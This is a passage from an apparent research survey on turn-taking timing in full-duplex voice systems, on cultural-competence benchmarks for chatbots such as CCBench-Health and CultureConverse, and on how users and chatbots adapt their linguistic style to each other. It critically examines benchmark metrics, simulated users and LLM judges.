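|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 1.6 | User | "I'd like a table for Friday" |
| 2.3 to 3.5 | User | "at about eight o'clock." |
| 3.9 to 5.9 | Assistant | "Certainly, and how many of you will there be?" |
| 5.7 to 6.3 | User | "Four of us." |

The user pauses for 0.7 seconds in the middle of the request. The assistant then leaves a gap of 0.4 seconds, which is also its response latency. The user's answer overlaps with the assistant's question by 0.2 seconds, so the answer's latency is −0.2 seconds.

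Suppose the assistant spoke after half a second of silence. It would start at 2.1 seconds, in the middle of the request, and the two would overlap when the user continued at 2.3 seconds. Waiting for 0.8 seconds of silence would avoid the overlap but double the later gap from 0.4 to 0.8 seconds. This problem is common because pauses within a turn tend to be longer than gaps between speakers, according to earlier research cited in *Talking Turns* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025).

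People in conversation predict when a turn will end. Planning even one word takes at least 600 milliseconds, while most gaps between turns last only 100 to 300, so a listener has to start preparing an answer before the speaker finishes. A full-duplex system, which can listen and speak at the same time, can in principle do something similar.

### What remains in typed chat

Typed chat hides most of this because the interface decides whose turn it is. The user writes a message, sends it and waits for the answer. Neither side can say "mm" halfway through the other's sentence, and a delay usually reflects typing or computing speed rather than manners. But a typed conversation still has some structure:

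- Openings: a user may greet the chatbot before asking for anything, and the chatbot may return the greeting or go straight to business.
- Length of turn: a chatbot may answer in one line or, like the models that corrected false statements, in 47.
- Follow-up questions: a chatbot may answer at once or, like PragAlign, ask for a missing fact first.
- Closings: a chatbot may stop when it has answered or end with an offer of more help, which some users may feel obliged to acknowledge.

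Researchers could easily record how many messages precede the request, how long each turn is, how many answers end in a question, and how many messages follow the final answer. For comparison, they would need conversations between people in the same language and setting. A test that scores a single reply, such as TaarofBench, cannot measure how a conversation opens or closes. The studies of speech described here don't measure these features either, so they provide no cross-cultural figures for typed chat.

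### Japanese and English voice systems

Moshi is a full-duplex model that processes its own speech and the user's as parallel streams. Ohashi, Iizuka and colleagues (2025) adapted it to Japanese in *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System*. They trained it on about 60,000 hours of podcasts and YouTube conversations, and then on 344 hours of dialogue with each speaker on a separate channel. In each of 709 trials, they gave the resulting model, J-Moshi, the first ten seconds of a recorded conversation and had it generate the next twenty. They compared the output with published figures for the English Moshi.

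| Seconds per minute of conversation | Overlap | Pauses |
|---|---|---|
| People speaking Japanese | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| J-Moshi | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| People speaking English | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| Moshi | 1.2 | 13.2 |

J-Moshi produced about four times as much overlap as Moshi, and people also overlapped more in Japanese than in English. Ohashi and colleagues conclude that J-Moshi learned a Japanese pattern of turn-taking. This is plausible, though conditions were not identical for the two languages. Both models still overlapped less than people did and paused about twice as much.

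Listeners gave J-Moshi's conversations 2.67 out of 5 for naturalness and 2.19 for meaningfulness, compared with 4.46 and 4.45 for the real recordings. So the model had picked up some of the rhythm of Japanese conversation, but listeners found what it said hard to follow, a problem that counts of overlap would not reveal.

*DuplexChat* (Nakata, Saito and Saruwatari, 2026) compares the two languages on a larger scale. Its corpus contains 282,634 hours of English and 132,723 hours of Japanese podcast dialogue, which developers can use to train voice systems. The counts below describe human speakers and come from random samples of about 700 English and 900 Japanese dialogues.

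| | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Turn exchanges per minute | 10.5 | 6.2 |
| Average length of turn | 4.0 seconds | 7.9 seconds |
| Backchannels per minute | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| Time with both people speaking | 21% | 10% |
| Turn changes that overlap | 50% | 48% |

Japanese and English speakers were about equally likely to overlap at a turn change (last row), but Japanese speakers changed turns more often. This gives about 5.3 overlapping turn changes per minute in Japanese (10.5 × 0.50) and 3.0 in English (6.2 × 0.48). The additional backchannels in Japanese add more simultaneous speech.

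The size of the difference is less certain than its direction. The original podcasts mix both voices on one track, and a model had to separate them. It did this less well in Japanese, and if one voice leaked onto the other's track, it would be counted as overlap. Podcast hosts also talk for an audience. However, a 2007 study of telephone calls by Yuan, Liberman and Cieri, whose abstract Language Log quotes, also found more short overlaps at turn changes in Japanese than in the other languages it covered. People in that study overlapped less with strangers than with people they knew. This complicates the choice of which human conversations a chatbot should imitate, because a voice assistant is closer to a stranger than to a podcast co-host, at least at first.

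### How benchmarks score timing

Full-Duplex-Bench, an English benchmark that several later ones build on, uses fixed time windows. Its main measure is the takeover rate, the share of cases in which the system starts to speak. A high rate is good when the user has finished a turn but bad when the user has only paused. The benchmark also measures response latency, and faster replies score better.

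Arora and colleagues use a trained model to judge turn-taking. Every 40 milliseconds, it predicts whether the next moment will bring continued speech, a backchannel, a turn change, an interruption or silence. A voice system does well if its behaviour fits these predictions. Eleven participants, made up of the researchers and their colleagues, talked to Moshi and to a simpler system that chains separate programs for recognising speech, writing a reply and reading it aloud. Gaps took up 12% of the time with Moshi and 32% with the simpler system. Moshi also interrupted aggressively and at unlikely moments, and both systems rarely produced backchannels. But the model was trained on English telephone calls, so "unlikely" means that people in those calls seldom interrupted at such moments.

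Zhang, Thebaud and colleagues (2026), in *TurnNat*, combine everything into one score. Their model looks two seconds ahead in four steps and predicts whether each of two speakers will be talking in each step, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns. The less likely the model considered the pattern that actually occurred, the more unnatural the timing. If p is the probability that the model gave to that pattern, its surprise is −ln p, which is 0.7 for a pattern with a probability of 50% and 4.6 for one with 1%. The score is:

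naturalness = −½ × (average surprise + average surprise of the worst quarter)

where the averages cover the points at which someone starts or stops talking. Counting the worst quarter separately keeps one bad interruption from disappearing in an otherwise smooth conversation.

To check the score, Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 clips of real conversation and altered a copy of each, for instance by delaying a reply by 1.2 to 2 seconds or inserting two or three extra backchannels. The best version of the model scored the original higher in 88% of pairs. Native English speakers, who heard 150 of the pairs, preferred the original in 70% of their judgements. Some departures from typical timing evidently don't bother listeners much.

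The model was trained on 250 hours of English conversation, so it might score ordinary Japanese timing as unnatural. At the rates counted in the podcasts, a clip of 20 to 25 seconds would contain about one more backchannel in Japanese than in English. That is fewer than the two or three that Zhang and colleagues inserted, but the score penalizes changes in that direction. They name more languages as future work.

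### A 0.4-second allowance for two languages

*M3-DuplexBench* (Fukuda, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tests systems in English and Japanese, using about an hour of recorded casual conversation in each language and another hour of synthetic question-and-answer dialogue. It applies the same definitions to both languages. A speaker change with up to 0.4 seconds of overlap is an ordinary turn change, and one with more overlap is a "barge-in", an interruption after which the system should stop talking quickly.

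This limit may not work equally well for both languages. In the published counts for the casual conversations of the main test set, 119 of 379 English speaker changes (31%) exceeded it, compared with 269 of 618 in Japanese (44%). The difference was similar in the development set, a larger collection for building systems (36% in English and 46% in Japanese). The Japanese speakers may have interrupted more, or many of these may have been friendly overlaps, in which case the benchmark rewards a Japanese system for falling silent when a person would have kept talking. The recordings come from different collections, so the counts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Researchers could ask native speakers which overlaps they would call interruptions, and set the limit for each language accordingly.

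Under another fixed limit, any stretch of speech of up to 0.8 seconds counts as a backchannel. In the restaurant example, "Four of us" lasts 0.6 seconds, so under the benchmark the assistant should keep talking while the user answers its question.

M3-DuplexBench also compares the system's latency with how long the person in the recording took to reply at the same point. This measure needs no universal ideal latency, since a slow Danish conversation would call for slow replies. A faster system does not necessarily score better. In casual English conversation, Moshi-RL (a version of Moshi with further training) had an average latency of 0.58 seconds, and BayLing-Duplex took 1.67 seconds. Yet BayLing-Duplex was slightly closer to human timing, with an average error of 1.42 seconds against 1.47, although a difference that small could be due to chance.

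Neither Japanese system distinguished well between finished turns and pauses. J-Moshi spoke after 32% of finished turns and during 23% of pauses, while the rates for LLM-jp-Moshi, another Japanese version of Moshi, were 84% and 69%. The English Moshi did much better, at 73% and 26%, but Freeze-Omni, another English system, also did poorly, at 80% and 62%. The systems also had different training and were tested on different recordings, so these results don't show that Japanese turns are harder to predict.

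Many of these systems respond so slowly that cultural differences in timing are a secondary problem. Their average latency in casual conversation ranged from 0.58 to 4.92 seconds in English and was about 2 seconds for both Japanese systems, whereas average response times for Danish and Japanese speakers differ by less than half a second. Some commercial systems are now fast enough for that difference to matter. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live has a median latency of 0.31 seconds at its minimal thinking setting and 0.74 seconds at its high setting, a gap about as large as the one between Japanese and Danish speakers.

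### When silence or overlap is appropriate

*Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) argues that fixed windows fail even within one language, because the right timing depends on what the speaker wants. Someone who asks for the time wants an answer at once, but someone who trails off with "I don't know, maybe I should just quit?" may want time to think. Someone telling a story may welcome an "oh no" mid-sentence.

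The TACT benchmark contains 9,728 episodes, mostly from recorded English conversations. At least three people judged what the speaker wanted in each episode, choosing from six possibilities. People replied within a second in 78% of cases where the speaker wanted an immediate answer, but in only 12% where the question called for reflection and 7% where it was rhetorical. Moshi, one of the systems tested, replied within a second in at least 95% of cases of each kind. It also rarely came in early when it should have. When a speaker invited a backchannel, people began it while the speaker was still talking in 63% of cases, compared with 14% for PersonaPlex, a system based on Moshi, and under 6% for the other ten systems.

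TACT scores a reply against the whole range of times at which people reply in such a situation. Simplified, the cost is:

cost = ∫ w(t) × (P(t) − R(t))² dt

Here P(t) is the share of people who would have replied by time t, R(t) is 0 before the system replies and 1 afterwards, and w(t) gives more weight to the moments that matter most. Suppose half of all people reply at once, the other half after one second, and every moment has a weight of 1. A reply at 0, 0.5 or 1 second then gets a penalty of 0.25, and a reply at 2 seconds gets 1.25. Like the accepted range for written replies, this measure tolerates disagreement between people and also accepts a point in the middle that nobody chose. When the annotators disagree about what the speaker wants, TACT mixes the curves for the different possibilities, which brings it close to subjective correctness.

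Scoring with TACT instead of fixed windows changes the ranking considerably. Moshi came second of 11 systems under fixed windows because it is so fast, but tenth under TACT. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 came first under TACT with 0.47, far below the human score of 0.86. TACT's scores correlated with human judgements at 0.81, compared with 0.46 for fixed windows.

This is good evidence that a benchmark should not treat every silence as a failure or every overlap as rude. It does not show what timing is right in other languages, because Shamsaie and Modarressi fitted their curves to English conversations. A silence that sounds thoughtful to an English speaker may sound like a refusal elsewhere. Shamsaie and Modarressi published their method so that others can fit new curves, which would require annotators who know how people in each community use silence.

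### Tests in several languages and tests of adaptation

A test in several languages shows how well a system works in each one. M3-DuplexBench tests systems in English and Japanese, and the HumDial Challenge of 2026 includes English and Chinese data. In *Multimodal Transformer Models for Turn-taking Prediction*, Bae and Bennett (2025) had English and Korean speakers play a survival game with a talking avatar and found that a turn-prediction model made the conversation more fluid. A system could do well in all of these languages while using the same timing for everyone.

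None of these benchmarks tests whether a system changes its timing to suit the user's culture. J-Moshi does not demonstrate this kind of adaptation either, because it is a separate model trained on Japanese speech.

The closest experiment, in TACT, looked at individual speakers. Each system received a profile of the speaker's habits, such as usual reply times and tolerance for silence, drawn from that person's other conversations. Shamsaie and Modarressi then swapped in the profile of a speaker with opposite habits. The systems hardly used the profiles. On a scale where 0 means no change in timing, no system shifted by more than 0.024, while human behaviour differed by 0.23 between the two types of speaker.

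A similar experiment could test for cultural adaptation. Researchers could keep the system, language and request the same, but edit the recordings so that the user answers the system's questions at once in one version and after half a second in the other. If the system adapts, its own replies should come later in the slower version. Editing one person's voice would avoid comparing, say, Danish and Japanese speakers of English, who may differ in fluency as well as tempo. People from each culture would then have to judge whether they prefer the adapted timing, since a user who pauses to search for a word may still want a quick reply.

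## Simulated conversations in which the user's norms emerge gradually

Most tests of written style name the user's country in the prompt, but real users seldom mention theirs. A patient may mention a fast in passing, or agree with every suggestion and never ask a question, and the chatbot has to work out from these cues what kind of answer would suit the patient. Some researchers test this by having a language model play the user and reveal the user's norms over several messages.

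A model can fail a simulated conversation in more ways than a test that names the user's country. If the prompt includes "in Iran", the model has to recall an Iranian custom and act on it. If the model has only the conversation, it must first notice a cue and interpret it. A conversation can also show that a user rejects their own country's customs, which the country's name alone would not reveal.

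Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, separated these steps using units of measurement, which are standard within most countries. They wrote each conversation at six cue levels, from a bare question to the statement "I am from France". At a level in between, the user might mention buying a thermometer at Fnac, a French retailer. The user then asks for the temperature shown in a picture, and the model should answer in Celsius for a French user and in Fahrenheit for an American.

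After a single cue, models could name the user's country about 80% of the time when asked, but their choice of units improved much more slowly. After two cues, they could name the country almost perfectly but still often used the wrong units. Stating the country outright narrowed the gap for every model family except Llama. Telling a model to infer the user's background before answering also helped a lot, especially with larger models. So a model that fails to adapt may still have identified the user's country correctly. Manners pose a further difficulty, because a user's country doesn't determine what that particular person wants.

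### Sixty patients with mixed norms

*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed around that difficulty. It defines cultural competence as inferring and adapting to values that a user signals. Its benchmark CCBench-Health applies this definition to medical advice, using ten invented patients, or personas, for each of six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese).

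The norms come from health profiles by Mosaica, a knowledge base that draws on interviews with the communities. A model extracted 95 norms and the values behind them, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They randomly decided whether each persona holds each value (+1) or not (−1). The average score of the values behind a norm determines the persona's stance on it. For instance, the Afghan norm of hesitating to ask questions is based on respect for authority and politeness. A persona with both values follows the norm, a persona with neither avoids it, and a persona with only one is neutral.

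Assigning values at random is a good safeguard against treating all Afghans alike, but it can also produce unlikely people. Real values tend to cluster, so someone strict about religious modesty is probably not indifferent to religion in everything else.

GPT-5.2 wrote 18 background dialogues between each persona and an assistant. Fifteen start from the opening messages of real chatbot users, on subjects such as homework or speeches, and three start from questions about health or daily life. The researchers removed direct statements of origin but kept cues such as *namaste* or a remark about halal food. The tested model reads this history and then answers one of 52 health questions taken from an online forum, for a total of 3,120 combinations of persona and question.

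For each norm that a persona follows or avoids, GPT-5.2 wrote a recommendation for how the answer should account for it, then checked each answer against the resulting list. Norms the persona is neutral about don't count. For example, if a persona fasts during Ramadan, the answer should move medication to after sunset. In a worked example in GPT-5.2's judging instructions, advice to take the medicine after the evening meal passes even though it never mentions fasting, so an answer can satisfy an item by luck.

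### The follow rate and the avoid rate

The benchmark scores the two kinds of norm separately:

F = satisfied recommendations for followed norms / all recommendations for followed norms

A = satisfied recommendations for avoided norms / all recommendations for avoided norms

F is the follow rate and A is the avoid rate. The overall score is their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of the two:

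score = 2FA / (F + A)

With the conversation history, GPT-5.2 had a follow rate of 0.065 and an avoid rate of 0.517. Its score is therefore 2 × 0.065 × 0.517 / (0.065 + 0.517), or about 0.115. Even a perfect avoid rate would have raised this only to 0.122, because the follow rate is so low.

Varadarajan and colleagues also tested the models with the health question alone, and with a full list of the persona's norms in place of hints:

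| Model | Follow rate: question only | Follow rate: history | Follow rate: norms listed | Avoid rate: question only | Avoid rate: history | Avoid rate: norms listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.222 | 0.473 | 0.517 | 0.509 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.021 | 0.049 | 0.267 | 0.382 | 0.453 | 0.394 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.023 | 0.044 | 0.237 | 0.382 | 0.460 | 0.277 |
| Llama 90B | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.145 | 0.397 | 0.379 | 0.255 |
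| Qwen 3.5 | 0.014 | 0.062 | 0.009 | 0.286 | 0.437 | 0.009 |

(Qwen often reasoned at length without giving a final answer when it had extra context, which helps to explain its last figures.)

GPT-5.2's avoid rate was already 0.473 with no information about the user, and the 18 dialogues added only 0.044. Most of its success with avoided norms therefore comes from its default style and content. A chatbot's ordinary answer addresses one patient, discusses the problem frankly and recommends standard medicine, which happens to suit someone who doesn't want to consult elders or discuss the problem indirectly. Varadarajan and colleagues call the avoid rate "stereotype resistance" but make much the same point about defaults. Without a history, the model has no cultural information on which to base a stereotype, so the avoid rate can't measure resistance to one.

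The published overall scores make the history look more useful than it was. For the question-only condition, the paper gives GPT-5.2 a score of 0.036, but the two rates it reports give a score of 0.065. The other four models' scores in that condition are also too low. If the rates are right, the history raised GPT-5.2's score by a factor of 1.8 rather than 3.2.

Prompting the model to look for cultural cues step by step before answering helped a little more, raising GPT-5.2's follow rate to 0.103. Listing the norms helped most, but even with the list, no model satisfied more than 27% of the recommendations for followed norms. Failure to infer the norms can't be the whole problem, since the list removes the need for inference. One explanation is that models have the information about the user's preferences but don't use it, as with the units of measurement. Another is that the checklists include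 too many norms for one answer. A Chinese persona follows or avoids almost 16 norms on average, and a sensible answer about a rash would not address them all. It is hard to tell how far 27% is below a good score without scores for answers by doctors who know the culture.

DeepSeek-R1 and Llama also had worse avoid rates with an exact list of what the persona avoids than with no information at all. They may have treated some of the listed norms as instructions to follow, including those marked as avoided.

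### Norms shown through style and norms stated outright

CCBench-Health has 36 communication norms, which the personas show through how they talk, and 59 practice norms, which they state. A Vietnamese persona may say "yes" to mean "I'm listening" without agreeing to the treatment, and the tested model has to infer this from the pattern of the conversation. A persona who leaves medical decisions to older relatives says so.

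For Afghan and Nepali personas, the models accommodated communication norms at higher rates than practice norms, even though stated norms should be easier to adapt to. The models did the opposite for Māori personas. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest that this is because Māori practices come with distinctive words and customs that are easy to spot in a conversation.

The researchers attribute the models' advantage with Afghan and Nepali users mainly to avoidance rather than to skill at recognizing a user's tone. The models did well when a persona did not observe the communication norm, and rarely adapted when the persona did. Suppose that one patient asks blunt questions about contraception and another hints at the subject. A frank answer suits the first patient, and a chatbot would probably have given one anyway. The second patient needs the chatbot to change its manner, which the models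 usually failed to do.

Reporting the question-only rates for each type of norm would test this. If the avoid rate for communication norms is as high without a history, the models did not respond to style. The Nepali result is also based on only four communication norms, so one or two easy ones could produce it.

The two types differ in content as well as in how the persona reveals them, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of how they are revealed. Halal food and indirect speech call for different changes to an answer, and one change may be easier to make. In a cleaner experiment, the persona would reveal the same norm in both ways. One version of a patient would say, "I prefer to discuss this indirectly," while the other would speak indirectly without saying so.

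Some norms don't fit typed chat well. For example, the Māori list includes using silence to think and expecting the assistant not to fill the pause, and the Nepali list includes treating the right hand as clean and the left as polluted when handling food or objects.

### GPT-5.2 as author, judge and contestant

GPT-5.2 wrote the background dialogues, helped to check them, selected the health questions, wrote the checklists and judged the answers. It was also one of the five models tested, and had the highest score with the conversation history, slightly ahead of Qwen (0.115 against 0.109). It may recognise hints in dialogues it wrote, or favour answers that resemble its own. All five models had low follow rates and much higher avoid rates when given the history, so favouritism towards GPT-5.2 can't explain that contrast, though all five results depend on the same checklists and judge.

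Two people checked the judge on 50 answers. They agreed with each other 74% of the time, and the judge agreed with one 64% of the time and the other 62%. Varadarajan and colleagues consider the judge a robust proxy for people on this basis, which seems generous. GPT-5.2 satisfied about 29% of recommendations overall. If a judge and a person each approved answers at random at that rate, they would agree 0.29² + 0.71² = 59% of the time. The approval rates in the sample may have been different, but agreement of 62% to 64% is weak support for small differences between models or types of norm.

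The check of the dialogues had better results. In the sampled dialogues where a norm came up, two people agreed completely on whether the persona followed or avoided it, so the cues were usually clear enough for a human reader. GPT-5.2 agreed with the two people 79% and 88% of the time.

The paper is also inconsistent about which models it tested. The description of the experiment lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the results tables have DeepSeek-R1 in its place. This doesn't affect the figures for GPT-5.2, but the published results include none for Claude.

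### Constraints that come out over several turns

In CCBench-Health, the conversation is finished before the tested model sees it, so the model cannot ask the user anything or recover from a mistake. In *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the model takes part in the conversation. The benchmark covers ten regions of East and Southeast Asia and 58 groups within them, such as Malaysian Chinese Buddhists and Taoists. GPT-5 mini plays the user and follows a plan of three to five phases, each of which reveals more of the situation. The tested model sees only the messages, while the judge, also GPT-5 mini, sees a hidden list of taboos, safety risks and criteria for success.

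In one dialogue, a Malaysian Chinese father is arranging a morning tea ceremony at a hotel before his child's wedding. He first asks what he should get in writing. Then he mentions that elders will arrive at seven and that he is bringing ritual items. He doesn't say until his third message that the items include incense, which may break the hotel's fire rules. A good assistant would ask about the items early, or at least revise its advice once he mentions the incense.

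Tan and colleagues tested 18 models on 14,610 dialogues each, half in English and half in a regional language. The judge scored helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from 1 to 5 and recorded whether the assistant avoided every listed taboo and safety risk.

| Model | Average score | Dialogues with no violation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 4.28 | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.11 | 91.0% |
| Average of 18 models | 3.73 | 81.2% |
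| Mistral Small | 3.25 | 68.4% |

These scores measure the quality of the help and do not isolate style. An assistant could give the father excellent advice in a manner he finds abrupt and still score well. In another dialogue, a young Singaporean woman asks in Mandarin for help with the rites on the seventh day after her mother's death. The assistant begins with a phrase that literally offers condolences on her behalf instead of to her. The assistant received 4 for helpfulness and 5 for both honesty and harmlessness, but the scores do not show whether the judge noticed the phrase. A separate set of scores rates the naturalness and plausibility of the whole dialogue, including the simulated user's side.

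GPT-5 mini served as both the simulated user and the judge, and it also ranked first, ahead of two other OpenAI models. Tan and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias and had 42 people from the regions rate 1,250 dialogues. The judge was within one point of the human consensus 90.1% of the time, while pairs of people were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. The judge had the easier comparison, though, because a consensus of three ratings varies less than one person's rating. The assistant in those dialogues could also see the hidden criteria, unlike the assistants in the benchmark. GPT-5 mini matched people better than ten other candidate judges did, which supports its general accuracy but does not rule out a preference for its own answers. Rescoring the same dialogues with another company's model could test for that preference.

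### What simulated users can and cannot show

The main advantage of a simulated user is control. Researchers know a persona's norms because they assigned them. They can remove the conversation history and repeat the question, as Varadarajan and colleagues did, to find out how much of a score comes from the chatbot's default answer. They can also change a single norm while keeping everything else the same, which is impossible with real people.

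However, simulated users have a default style. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared 451 people with 31 models playing the user in customer-service benchmark tasks, a role normally given to models. GPT-4o used polite wording in 49.0% of its messages, while people did so in 15.3%. Only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. The models also volunteered too much information at the start and rarely got angry. Most general-purpose simulators inflated the tested assistant's success rate, to as much as 77.8%, compared with 63.6% with people.

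For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for similar shopping tasks in English. Words such as "please" and "thank you" appeared in 39.2% of simulated users' messages and 19.9% of people's. This difference was larger than the differences between the groups of people. The simulated users also matched some groups less closely than others. Among adults under 35, the average gap between an assistant's success with simulated and real users was 13.0 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 18.9 for Indian participants.

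Norms shown through style are particularly hard to simulate. If a model writes every persona politely, a deferential patient is hard to distinguish from the others, but if it exaggerates the deference, the cue becomes clearer than a real patient would make it. In either case, the tested model is responding to another model's imitation of an Afghan or Nepali patient. CultureConverse reduces one known flaw by controlling when each fact emerges, but GPT-5 mini still chooses the wording.

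Better prompts have not reliably made simulated users resemble real ones. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that simulated search users wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users, and that a classifier could still tell the two apart after every prompt change the researchers tried. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a prompt based on their findings, some features became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Seshadri and colleagues had more success telling simulated users to be less polite, which brought results closer to those with people for some of the worst-matched groups. Combining models may also help. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found that 24 simulators missed different parts of real behaviour in coding and writing tasks, and took first steps towards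 pairing those that complement each other.

Zhou and colleagues recommend running the broad comparison with simulators, then checking whether the models rank the same when people complete a smaller set of tasks. For CCBench-Health, patients from the six cultures could write some of the background dialogues in their own words and say whether the answers suit them. If the models still accommodated communication norms mainly for patients who don't follow them, the finding would no longer depend on how GPT-5.2 simulates a reserved patient.

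## Recorded conversations and studies of users

Transcripts of real conversations show how users and chatbots write to each other, but usually not what the user thought of the chatbot's manner. Researchers can ask people directly in surveys and experiments, though many of these cover only one country.

### Convergence, divergence and maintenance

People who talk to each other often begin to sound alike. Communication accommodation theory grew out of this observation, which researchers first made about accents. The theory distinguishes three strategies, which *The influence of firm's feedbacks on user-generated content's linguistic style matching* illustrates with speed of speech, pauses and smiles. Speakers can become more like the other person (convergence), become less like them (divergence) or carry on as before (maintenance). A Glaswegian in London might soften her accent in a job interview,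 strengthen it when someone mocks it, and leave it alone with friends.

In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their summary of the theory that speakers tend to converge towards the more prestigious variety of a language, and that a speaker who is able to converge may choose not to.

Similar wording can also arise without any social motive, because reading a word makes it easier to use. A language model generates each reply from the preceding conversation, so it may repeat a user's habits simply because they appear there.

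### Language style matching

A common measure of similarity is language style matching, or LSM:

LSM = 1 − |U − C| / (U + C)

The score is 1 − |U − C|/(U + C), where U is the share of the user's words in a given category, such as pronouns, and C is the chatbot's share. It is 1 when the two shares are equal and 0 when only one side uses such words. If pronouns make up 12% of the user's words and 8% of the chatbot's, the score is 1 − 4/20 = 0.80. If the chatbot's share falls to 3%, the score is 1 − 9/15 = 0.40. Researchers often use function words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions, because these depend less on the topic than nouns do.

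The score doesn't show which side adapted to the other, since rates of 12% and 8% give the same result whichever side has the higher rate. It also doesn't show that either side adapted, because two strangers who have always used pronouns at the same rate will score 1 in their first exchange.

### Users from different countries

Chang and Wang (2025), in *Communication Accommodation Between Large Language Models and Users Across Cultures (Student Abstract)*, used LSM to compare users by country, and they published a longer version as *Convergence, Reciprocity, and Asymmetry*. Both papers analyse PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. They use the same 112 word categories and report the same coefficients and percentages, so they count as one study. (The longer paper gives its sample as 1,500 conversations in one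 place, which is really the number of participants.)

The researchers assigned each user the Hofstede scores of their country of birth and sorted countries into four groups on each dimension. Only power distance had a significant effect on style matching, and only for words of necessity such as "must" and "have to". Matching on these words was 0.16 higher for users from the most hierarchical countries than for those from the least hierarchical.

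This is weak evidence of a cultural difference. Chang and Wang corrected for testing 112 categories but apparently not for testing each on six dimensions, which makes 672 comparisons. If these were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this extreme about 18% of the time. The formula also adds 0.0001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the score is a perfect 1 when neither side uses a word of necessity. Higher matching could therefore mean that both sides avoided words like "must".

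Chang and Wang also conclude that users and chatbots grow more alike as they talk. Of the 98 categories whose trend differed significantly from the average trend, 40 were below it and 58 were above it, and Chang and Wang call those 58 convergent. But many trends in any set will be above average, and a category in which matching fell would still count as convergent if the average fell faster.

To find out who adapts to whom, the researchers used Granger causality, which tests whether one side's past behaviour improves predictions of what the other does next. If the user's earlier word use helps predict the chatbot's, the chatbot counts as adapting. The table gives the share of significant tests for the lowest and highest groups of countries on each dimension.

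| Dimension | A high score means | Chatbot adapts to user (low, high) | User adapts to chatbot (low, high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Unequal power is accepted | 66%, 62% | 31%, 25% |
| Individualism | Personal goals come first | 64%, 72% | 37%, 33% |
| Masculinity | Achievement outranks cooperation | 56%, 71% | 22%, 34% |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Ambiguity is uncomfortable | 73%, 55% | 37%, 18% |
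| Long-term orientation | Planning ahead matters most | 72%, 47% | 46%, 18% |
| Indulgence | People are free to enjoy life | 52%, 81% | 19%, 46% |

All of these differences were significant except those in chatbot adaptation by power distance and in user adaptation by individualism. In every group, chatbots adapted to users more often than users adapted to chatbots.

The differences between countries are harder to interpret. A group with more participants will produce more statistically significant results even if everyone adapts equally. The chatbot's adaptation was most frequent where culture is indulgent, short-term oriented, individualist, masculine and tolerant of uncertainty, a profile that fits the United States well. A large number of American participants could therefore produce much of the pattern. The conversations are also short, averaging 3.4 exchanges, which leaves little room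 for a trend to appear.

### Who adapts more

Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) point out in *Who Accommodates Whom?* that Chang and Wang had no baseline for the similarity to expect between any user and any chatbot. Chen and colleagues supplied one for 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT transcripts. They compared the rates of ten kinds of function word in each message with those in the partner's previous message, and then with those in a random message from another conversation. The difference between the two similarities measures how much more closely a message matches its partner's previous message than an unrelated one.

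On a scale where 1 means identical proportions of function words, this difference was 0.068 for GPT-4o and 0.037 for its users, so the model adapted about 1.8 times as much. It adapted most in its first reply, where the difference was 0.171, and then settled at the lower level. Users adapted gradually, by about 0.004 per turn, mainly in their use of "I" and "you".

Part of users' drift toward GPT-4o's language may have nothing to do with the chatbot. Users said "I" less as the conversation went on, and because GPT-4o seldom uses the word, this made their language more similar. But people in recorded telephone calls with strangers also said "I" less over time. Although similarity rose on average, it rose in only 50.2% of the chatbot conversations.

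*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) also uses WildChat, but covers about 35,000 conversations with older ChatGPT models in eight languages. It measures convergence, which is how much more likely a reply is to contain a certain kind of word when the previous message contained one. If a chatbot uses "not" or a similar word in 50% of all its replies, but in 70% of replies to messages that contain one, its convergence on negation is 0.20. The study compares its results with those from two collections of English conversations between people.

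| Who adapts | Function words, average | Negation | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, to its users | 0.068 | 0.213 | 0.442 |
| Users, to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.081 | 0.141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.036 | −0.005 | 0.132 |
| People asking others for technical help | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.104 |

Users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to each other, except on negation, where they adapted more. ChatGPT adapted roughly twice as much as its users on function words and three times as much on nouns. Much of the difference on nouns is probably due to subject matter, since the nouns counted include "code" and "function", which a chatbot can hardly avoid when helping with code.

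ChatGPT adapted more than its users in all eight languages, which also included Chinese, Russian and Turkish. This pattern is more reliable than the differences between languages. Italian had the highest average for function words (0.135), but the Italian word list covers only five of the nine categories, and one of them, quantifiers such as "many", scored unusually high. Blevins found no consistent trend over turns, whereas Chen and colleagues found that users slowly converged. Both results can be right, because a user who adapts equally to every message may still end up closer to the chatbot overall.

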